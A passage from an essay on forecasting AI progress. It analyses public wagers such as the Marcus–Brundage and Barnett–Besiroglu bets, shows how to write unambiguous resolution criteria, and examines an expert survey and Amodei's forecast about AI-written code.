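Only the last two events, self-improvement and strong AGI, would be strong evidence to both sides. Strong AGI is the ultimate question, so self-improvement is the best candidate for a crux, but the essay gives it no deadline, resolution criteria or update rule. The other disputes between these authors mostly concern AI more advanced than today's. For example, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that progress has strict "speed limits".

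Even measurements of AI research may not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on the CSET workshop, describes how each side can explain away evidence against its view. If a model struggles with a mouse and keyboard, people who expect fast progress can blame the software around it and predict that the model will catch up quickly. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the rest will be harder.

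The workshop participants did agree on what to watch, including whether AI can complete tasks that take people months, handle messy tasks with no clear measure of success, and learn new skills on the job. Toner and colleagues also arrange AI research into a ladder, from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy, and suggest timing how quickly AI climbs it. Reaching the top rungs would be the most informative sign, but AI may do so only shortly before it can do everything. Signs inside companies include how often people still have to review AI's work and whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If researchers do keep finding such work, that supports the slower view.

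The joint essay promised to develop metrics that would distinguish its two futures in advance. A related project followed in April 2026, without any *AI 2027* author. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX, in which 17 researchers with differing views on AI's future test agents on long real-world tasks. In the first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which needed human help, and the test cost about $1,000. The researchers also plan to test the automation of AI research. That test could become a crux if each researcher published beforehand the probability of success and the timeline they would hold after either result.

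## Public wagers as signposts

A public wager about AI has an event, a deadline and some way of judging the outcome, as a signpost does, but it has stakes instead of an update rule. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a wager between Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his doubts about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

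### What the odds reveal

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If p is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, he breaks even when

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

which gives p = 20/22, or about 91 percent. Someone who cares only about the money should take Brundage's side if they put the probability above that figure, and Marcus's side if they put it below. The bet therefore suggests that Brundage was at least 91 percent confident, but Marcus could have thought the chance was 5 percent or 85 percent. A note in the terms advises readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

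This makes it hard to know how much credit Marcus should get if he wins. Under Christiano's scoring in bits, Marcus would beat Brundage's 91 percent by about 3.4 bits if his own forecast had been 5 percent, but by only 0.7 if it had been 85 percent. Bettors can avoid the problem by publishing their probabilities along with the stakes.

Brundage's break-even point of 91 percent assumes that he minds losing the money, but both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the winner only chooses where all $22,000 goes. If they would have given the money away anyway, the break-even point is still 91 percent, but the stakes are smaller. For example, if Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does half as much good per dollar as his own, sending it $20,000 costs him the equivalent of $10,000. If he likes both charities equally, he loses only some reputation. Marcus and Brundage say the pledge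 reflects the bet's purpose of contributing concrete predictions to public discussion.

### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

The tasks come from lists Marcus had proposed for earlier bets. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because robot hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had followed it less closely. They expected that ordinary adults could do four of the remaining ten tasks, that two would need an expert, and that four would challenge the most capable people alive.

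A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result. The judges have broad discretion and may take months. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system for it. The AI can be adapted to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

Marcus and Brundage later relaxed the mathematics task, which originally required AI to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who first framed the task. The AI must now succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that can be reached with a limited amount of extra reading. The terms list that limit as "TBA".

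Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of the three that require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 89 percent chance of success for him to be 91 percent sure of at least eight.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander argues that Brundage let Marcus off too easily. Alexander says Marcus's public statements suggest that modern AI is mostly hype, but the bet is about whether AI will soon match the greatest human achievements. Someone who doesn't think AI is mostly hype could still bet on Marcus. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. On related questions, forecasters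 there gave a 99 percent chance that AI would read novels reliably before 2030 and a 90 percent chance that it would convert mathematical proofs.

A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that AI is mostly hype. If his chance of winning is 99 percent under that view and 83 percent under the ordinary view, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise an observer's confidence in the hype view from 50 percent to 54. A win for Brundage would favor the ordinary view by a ratio of 17.

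### The count in late 2026

At the end of 2025, Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not do any four of the ten tasks. This agreed with Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four by then. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten. Brundage does not seem to have published a count. Taylor records him as predicting in 2025 that AI would be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

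| Task | Why counts can differ |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | One invented detail might be a failure, and the terms give no test for laughing at the right moment. |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | The terms don't say how many mistakes "reliably" allows. |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | A reader may judge the typical article or the worst one. |
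| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Success at several games may not show success at "almost any". |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | One false citation in a thousand briefs might or might not matter. |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Professional programmers seldom manage this either. |
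| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement | The verdict depends on taste, and AI has to manage both kinds of book. |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | The verdict depends on taste, since no award is necessary. |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | People disagree about how much help AI had with its recent proofs and whether mathematics counts. |
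| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI has written enormous formal proofs, but the task requires 20 out of 20 papers. |

The result in several rows depends on how strictly a reader treats invented facts. Marcus's first example of what machines still struggle with is to "not make stuff up", and the tasks on films, biographies and legal briefs all forbid inventions. A reader who tolerates rare errors might therefore count several tasks as done when a strict reader would count none. Marcus also counted what AI "has solved", but the judges will ask what is feasible at modest cost. That standard favours Brundage, although the demand for some generality makes it harder for him to win.

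On 20 November 2026, after Marcus's count, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was made with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for arguments that computers can check, and independent mathematicians verified it, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof makes translating twenty papers into Lean look feasible, though nobody seems to have run the bet's test.

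It is harder to say whether the proof satisfies the task on discoveries. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it amazing but says that Alpöge guided the work over months and that current AI could not have done it alone. If he is right, the proof fails the condition of "little or no human involvement". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that AI's recent proofs give people no insight, which would be a reason to deny that they are paradigm-shifting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that this was the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign, and that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected it in 2035. That makes the proof strong evidence of fast progress, but the judges have to apply the bet's wording.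 Discovery is probably Brundage's best chance among the three hardest tasks, and AI has another year to make one with less help.

### The Barnett and Besiroglu offer

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave AI a more than 30 percent chance of reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur before 2026. They also offered a 2030 version in which they would risk one dollar for every three they could win. Barnett later reviewed each milestone.

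| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80 percent in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI | Guessing scores 25 percent, and the trend pointed above 90 percent within a few years. |
| A training run with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would easily have been enough. |
| Over 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems were routine. |
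| Over 80 percent on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Programs could pass the checks without being correct. |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is. |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at about human speed | The bet against this one was still fundamentally right. |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime. |

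Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. To break even, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50 percent chance of winning the first bet and a 25 percent chance of winning the second. When he announced the bets, Barnett said he expected to lose the second but thought it was worth taking at those odds. Readers who took that bet as a forecast that AI would stall misunderstood it.

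Later in 2022, a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems, found many simple, and lowered his estimates of his chances of winning to about 50 and 25 percent, the break-even points. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the first deadline. By the end of 2025, AI had met the mathematics and exam milestones, but the robot and Tesla milestones seemed unmet.

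The way Barnett and Besiroglu combined the milestones also worked against them. Suppose each had a 30 percent chance and all were independent. The chance of at most one is then

0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ = 8% + 25% = 33%

so they would probably lose the even-odds bet although each milestone was unlikely. If all seven had instead depended on a single cause with a 30 percent chance, they would have won 70 percent of the time. Brundage has the opposite problem, since he needs success on nearly everything.

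In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two explanations for the loss. His timelines had been too long, and he had not checked where existing trends would lead. Only the first explanation is a reason to change a timeline. He did move his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047, and his date for AI scoring very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025.

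One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim, because the bet had tested it and he had lost. Barnett replied that regulation or war could delay social change for years after AI became impressive. The milestones were a one-sided test: if AGI were only a few years away, at least two would almost certainly have occurred, so their absence would have been strong evidence against short timelines, but they could occur decades before AI transformed anything. Barnett and Besiroglu had not said what they would believe if they lost, so this argument began only after the result was clear.

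### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In an older wager, made in 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges would be unable to tell it from a person in conversation. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules and describes the bet as the first that the Long Now Foundation would administer. The winner chooses a charity to receive the proceeds, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the total stake as $20,000. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a much-publicised Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking and did not claim victory.

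Forecasters favour Kurzweil to win his bet. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85 percent in October 2025, while traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60 percent in July 2025. Much of the doubt may concern the test itself. One trader discussing Manifold's *AGI When?* expects the foundation to hold a test in 2029 but thinks nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. On that view, Kurzweil could lose even if AI is far more capable than he imagined, unless Kapor concedes.

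### Where money is a poor measure

Money that bettors deposit for years can't earn a return elsewhere. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on $1,500 over almost eight years, which one commenter called worse than an index fund. If the stock market had grown by 7 percent a year, $1,500 in shares would have become about $2,500, while depositing the money and winning the bet would have left him with only $2,000. He would have done better with the shares even if he had been certain to win. Barnett and Besiroglu, depositing $500, would have needed a 42 percent chance of winning to break even, rather than 25 percent. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* considers this kind of cost in assessing the Long Now Foundation's betting site, and calls the site dysfunctional as a prediction market. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace their long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Bettors can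 also pay only at the end, but then each has to trust the other to pay.

People with short timelines have a further reason to refuse. They may expect to be dead, or to have little use for money, if they win. Suppose someone thinks a dollar will be worth a fifth as much to them if they win as if they lose. They would need to be 83 percent confident to accept an even bet, so at 80 percent they could sincerely believe the claim and still decline. When few people accepted Barnett's offer, one reader wondered whether the forum's members really believed in short timelines. It is impossible to tell from their refusals. Barnett suspected that most of them had not looked closely at the benchmarks.

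One remedy is to pay the person with short timelines first. Commenters on the offer described a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must pay Caplan if the world has not ended by 2030. But this works like a loan. Someone who receives $1,000 in April 2022 and owes $2,000 in January 2030 is paying about 9 percent interest a year, and would do better to borrow from a bank at 6 percent, whatever they believe about AI. kokotajlod (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, suggests that the person with short timelines instead pay now for something other than money, either the other person's promise to admit publicly if they later change their mind or two hours of discussion.

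Betting on a signpost that should arrive well before transformative AI avoids much of this trouble. The person who took the 2030 bet explained that it required only "frightening progress towards" an intelligence explosion by the deadline, not the explosion itself, so the winnings would probably still be useful. He also said the sum was too small to affect his life and that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously.

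The same stake matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. A comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* argues that judging sincerity by the size of a bet therefore makes rich people look more sincere. Marcus has repeatedly challenged Elon Musk, who predicts superhuman AI within a year or two, to bet. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how supporters raised the first offer to $500,000, and Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports an investor's offer to raise a later one to $10 million. Musk has not accepted any of these bets, but his silence is almost no evidence of his probabilities, because a billionaire has little reason to care about the money. The offers do show that Marcus was willing to risk something on his own view.

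A bet also shows only what the parties believed on the day they made it. In the wager on an AI market crash, one party lowered their estimate of their chance of winning to one in four, and later to about one in eight. At that point they expected to lose money on average, but they kept to the bet, so the stakes did not reveal the change.

### What a portfolio of bets adds

Several bets on the same event at different odds can narrow the range of probabilities a bettor might hold. If Marcus had also accepted even odds against eight tasks, observers would know that he put the chance at 50 percent or less. If he had risked $9 to win $1, they would know he put it at 10 percent or less. Varying the threshold would help with Alexander's complaint, because bets on three, five and eight tasks would separate the claim that AI is mostly hype from the claim that it won't soon write a great novel. Varying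 the deadline gives points on a timeline, as Barnett and Besiroglu's versions for 2026 and 2030 did.

A record of many bets also helps observers tell bad luck from overconfidence. Someone who is right to be 91 percent confident will still lose about one bet in eleven, so one loss would not prove that Brundage was overconfident. If he made ten independent bets at that confidence level and his confidence was justified, he would have only about a 5 percent chance of losing three or more.

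Bets on different subjects reveal more about how a person expects AI to develop. Besiroglu bet against rapid progress on benchmarks in 2022, and has since bet Litt that within five years AI will produce number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, at no more than $100,000 each. Barnett has one bet with Caplan on whether AI can pass Caplan's exams and another on explosive economic growth. He expects a long gap between AI achieving high scores and transforming the economy. Unlike his seven milestones, the two bets could show whether he is right.

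## Writing resolution criteria and how ambiguity defeats them

Marcus and Brundage wrote down their ten tasks, yet people can look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether several of the tasks are done or none are. Operationalization, which means turning a vague idea about the future into a question with resolution criteria, should prevent such disputes but seldom prevents all of them.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe a test, credited to Philip Tetlock, in which the writer imagines giving the question to a clairvoyant. If someone who could see the whole future still couldn't say whether the answer was yes, the question isn't ready. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because the clairvoyant would first have to know how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. For ideas like this, Metaculus suggests writing several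 narrower questions. A question about the decline of the United States as a world power might become three questions, about its rank by GDP, the dollar as a reserve currency and government debt.

### From a vague idea to a finished question

Suppose Owen would trust AI with an hour of office work but not a year of it, and would shorten his timeline if that changed. He first writes his signpost as "AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's job". A developer could claim to have met it after a demonstration on one tidy spreadsheet, and a sceptic could keep denying it indefinitely, so Owen revises it one part at a time.

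| Part | What Owen adds | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| System | One AI product that any company can buy, with no person doing or correcting the bookkeeping | A laboratory prototype, or a service with hidden staff |
| Threshold | It keeps the books of 20 companies with 10 to 50 employees throughout 2028. In at least 18 of them, its errors add up to less than 0.5 percent of sales. | A single easy success, and arguments over "as well as a bookkeeper" |
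| Deadline | June 30, 2029, for the auditors' report | An answer that is always a year away |
| Evidence source | A trial that a named university has agreed to run | Press releases and customers' anecdotes |
| Tools and compute | Ordinary accounting software, and a cost of at most $3,000 a month per company | A success too expensive to matter |
| Attempts | One run per company, without restarts | The best of fifty tries |
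| Exposure to the answers | Companies that have never published their accounts, and whose names the developer doesn't know beforehand | A product prepared for these particular books |
| Judge | Three independent auditors, deciding by majority | A verdict from Owen or the developer |
| Fallback | If the university cancels, another may run the same trial a year later. If none does, Owen annuls the question. | A "no" that only means nobody looked |

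Owen accepts 18 companies out of 20 because requiring all 20 would make the answer depend on the oddest company. *Best practices for question writing*, part of a dictionary of AI forecasting, makes the same point about jobs. AI may be able to do 99.999 percent of them long before it can do 100 percent, because of edge cases like "underwater basket weaving". The row on exposure matters more for AI than for most subjects, since a model can pass a test by having seen the answers in training.

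When a question names a source, it is unclear whether the question is about what the source reports or what is true. Metaculus assumes it is about what is true unless the text says otherwise, so its staff try to replace a source that is no longer available with an equivalent one. Owen cares about bookkeeping rather than this university, so he allows a substitute source.

The arranged trial is the most expensive part of Owen's question and probably the most useful. If he had waited for somebody else to run one, there would most likely have been no result, and we would have learned little about AI. Metaculus warns about questions that can't practically resolve "no", because they can only end in a yes or an annulment. But few forecasters can pay for a trial, and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Most signposts therefore rely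 on a test that somebody else already runs, whether or not it fits the idea behind the signpost.

Language models can now do much of the drafting. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, FutureSearch's agents started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and wrote 14,073 questions with criteria. Other agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could later find the answer. FutureSearch kept only the drafts with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. A forecaster checked 100 of these by hand and found three that needed annulling. FutureSearch estimates the overall annulment rate at about 4 percent, compared with a historical rate of roughly 8 percent on Metaculus.

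The problem in those three cases was missing data, not wording. Two questions named a source that didn't publish the necessary data, and a government shutdown stopped the data for the third. But the comparison favors the system, because its questions all resolved within three months, while some on Metaculus run for decades. Forecasters also rated 149 of the questions and rejected 8 percent of them as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. AI is not among the twelve topics that FutureSearch lists.

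### What loose and strict wording do to an update

Each row of Owen's table adds a way for the trial to fail for reasons unrelated to bookkeeping. For example, the AI might do excellent work but cost $3,100 a month. But if the wording is too loose, something trivial might count as a success.

Jonas's signpost shows the size of both effects. It had a 60 percent chance of resolving yes if timelines were short and a 20 percent chance if they were long, so a yes raised his probability of short timelines from 50 to 75 percent and a no lowered it to 33 percent. Suppose the side requirements fail 30 percent of the time even when AI has the ability, whichever hypothesis is true. The chances of a yes fall to 42 and 14 percent. Their ratio is still 3, so a yes still raises his probability to 75 percent, but a no lowers it only to 40 percent.

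Suppose instead that loose wording creates a 10 percent chance of a spurious yes if AI lacks the ability. The chances of a yes then become 64 and 28 percent. Jonas's estimate still falls to 33 percent after a no, but it rises only to 70 percent after a yes. Loose wording therefore makes a yes weaker evidence, as strict side requirements do for a no.

Loose wording does the most damage to unlikely signposts. Christiano gave an Olympiad gold an 8 percent chance and expected it to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. With the same 10 percent chance of a spurious yes, a yes should have raised his probability only to about 31 percent, because it would more likely have been spurious than real.

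### Graded words, misleading titles and unintended routes

Words like "major", "reliably" and "regularly" describe a matter of degree, so whoever judges the question has to choose the cut-off. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris about whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something. An arbiter had to settle the dispute and tighten the terms after most of the evidence was in.

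Questions about what somebody will say have a similar weakness. Metaculus's checklist for moderators advises against asking when a losing presidential candidate will "concede", because people under pressure to make a statement often choose vaguer words. A question about whether a company will announce that it has built AGI would risk the same problem. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tested language models as bettors on the exchange Kalshi, excluded all markets on whether someone would mention something, because models forecast them much worse. That may be because remarks are hard to predict rather than hard to judge. The paper also excluded a market whose resolution rule was underspecified.

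A question's title can imply something that its resolution criteria don't require. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites a Kalshi market about debt in which the two differed and many traders lost money. Kalshi later added a notice to the page. Metaculus's checklist requires a headline neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. The risk of a mismatch is high for AI questions because their titles contain words such as "general" and "human-level", while the criteria list particular tests. Anyone who reads only the title of Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI will expect more than its tests can show.

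An event can also meet the criteria without being what the writer had in mind. *Best practices for question writing* adapts an example from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament team. A question about a deadly incident in the South China Sea was meant to capture political conflict, but a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted. Similarly, nationalising Ford for its car manufacturing would have counted as nationalising an "AI lab", since Ford had a research division for self-driving cars.

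The answer to a question may also depend on an uninteresting factor. The dictionary's example is a question about when an AI will play the video game *Angry Birds* better than any human. Few teams seemed interested in the yearly contest, and scores had sometimes fallen. A good forecaster would therefore mostly be predicting whether anyone competent would enter, and a forecast date far in the future would be little evidence of how hard the game is for AI.

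### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to follow complicated instructions for pictures within three years. The best-known image model, DALL-E 2, could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Vitor thought fixing this would require something close to full human intelligence.

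The terms were more careful than those of most bets. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to whichever available image model Alexander judged best. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. The others involved a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. The model would draw ten images per prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular." If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

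Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them all with robots. Otherwise the requirement to draw people, which had nothing to do with following instructions, would have ruled the model out. Another Google model, Parti, got two pictures right and a third on its eleventh attempt, which didn't count.

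Readers objected that the pictures weren't right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to evaluate AI output, had his team grade them, and the team passed only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander had refused to pass a DALL-E 2 picture because the farmer stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it, but he then gave Imagen's robot farmer "a break". He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. The bet couldn't have been settled in 2022 anyway, because its original terms set the test for 2025.

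Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes the rest of the bet. In January 2024, Chen's team graded newer models for a forecasting contest and passed two pictures. In December 2024, Alexander thought Google's Imagen 3 had got three right, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling. A LessWrong post from around then, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, called its own images convincing but said that such a strict grader might not accept the basketball as red enough. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

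The wording of the bet stayed the same, but the models improved and Alexander stopped judging it himself. In the final round, unlike every earlier one, the result was so clear that the judge's strictness didn't matter.

The case also shows that an ability can have several dates. By Alexander's 2022 count, AI had probably met the terms before he made the bet, because Google announced Imagen in May and it took him until September to get someone there to run his prompts. One user later said, without ever posting the pictures, that Imagen had passed in September 2024. A question with a deadline at the end of 2024 could have resolved either way, depending on whether a private test or an informal grading counted. Criteria should therefore specify whether the deadline applies to when a system exists, when somebody demonstrates it or when its developer announces it. In one chart, Anthropic's *When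 AI builds itself* lists the model Mythos Preview twice, once for internal use and once for release.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the result of their bet showed. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander has a strong claim to have won on the specifics of the bet, but objects to the suggestion that AI has mastered compositionality, the skill of building a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander reports that the winning model failed on a harder prompt, which combined the fox, the lipstick, the basketball, the raven and the key with a newspaper, but he saw this as a difference of degree. The results on the five prompts fit either interpretation, and neither side had said in advance what a win would show about understanding.

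### The expert panel's 23 percent

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, it is a useful assistant. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

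The survey had instead asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning. Nadia and Owen could give the same answer even if their views were very different.

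| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 25% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 80% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 4% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

Even these answers depend on the scoring rule. The survey penalised the squared error, which makes the average of the possible shares the best answer. If it had penalised the absolute error, the best answer would have been 15 percent for Nadia and 4 percent for Owen, because each thinks rapid progress unlikely.

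The institute's researchers chose the unusual format partly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, while votes can still be counted. They also trusted the panel's collective judgment more than any single expert's, and argued that the problem had little effect on the report's main findings. The critics accepted that the problem concerned only one of 18 questions, but that question was among the few about AI progress in general.

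In early December 2025 the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The sentence is now accurate, but it's still unclear what the experts meant. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the scenario descriptions took up more than three pages. One critic suggested asking each person for both their own probability of rapid progress and a scorable forecast of the panel's vote.

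Another objection was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic considered this close to AGI, while some respondents thought AI had already reached it. People who disagree that much about the present can choose the same scenario in 2030 and mean different things by it.

### Amodei's forecast about code

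In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all code. He gave a number and a deadline, but didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as code.

The broadest reading of the forecast covers all the code in the world. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast on that basis after six months, Claude gave it an F. A narrower reading covers only Anthropic's code. Amodei told an interviewer in the autumn that the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then, when pressed, that it was true "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the forecast was probably false even at Anthropic if one counts lines merged, meaning lines that engineers add to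 a shared codebase. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted the head of Anthropic's coding product as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a later survey of developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, gave a much lower figure for the industry.

| Code counted | When | Share written by AI | Source |
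|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Autumn 2025 | About 40% | The Information |
| All code that reaches production | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% | The Information |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Autumn 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code at Anthropic, by a manager's account | January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Fortune |
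| Lines merged at Anthropic and traced to Claude | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| New code by surveyed developers | 2026 | 47% | Cross |

Some of these figures are rough. Claude's came from industry surveys, and Redwood's from public remarks and private conversations. Anthropic says its 80 percent is lower than its leaders' claims of 90 percent or more because the leaders count scripts and experimental code. It also calls its figure conservative, because it can't trace everything Claude writes and some of the remaining lines are generated automatically. The headline of Stan (2026), *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, doesn't mention merged lines.

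On most readings, the forecast had not come true by its six-month deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Redwood estimated that a sensible version would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei spoke, and thought a sceptic would have earned a little over one bit of credit. If single-use scripts had counted, Amodei might have earned the credit instead. Daring Fireball had saved the forecast expecting to laugh at it, but a year later its *Claim Chowder* (2026) said AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new lines of code.

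Defining the denominator in advance would have prevented most of the argument about the grade, but the measure has a deeper flaw, which is that AI's share of code can rise without AI replacing anyone's work. A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that "the denominator isn't fixed", because people write much more code once it becomes easier to produce. If a team still writes its usual 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of tests and charts, AI's share is 90 percent. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the other 20 percent is still 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024, though not all of it is handwritten.

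For someone with a timeline, the more informative number is how much AI speeds up AI development. Another commenter in the same thread proposes measuring how much longer the next Claude would take to build without the current one. That is much harder to observe than the share of code, which became popular as a signpost partly because a company can count lines. In March 2026, 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output about fourfold, but the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

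### Strict wording or an informed judge

Question writers can spell out the resolution details before the event, or state a principle and let somebody apply it afterward. *Systematizing Epistemics* calls these front-loading and back-loading, and argues that people should choose the balance deliberately instead of front-loading by habit.

Metaculus settles most of a question's details before forecasting starts, to be fair to forecasters. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two questions. For the same reason, the platform hesitates to change a question once people have forecast on it. Its staff may clarify a new question or fill a gap, but if a clarification would alter the meaning, they often annul the question instead.

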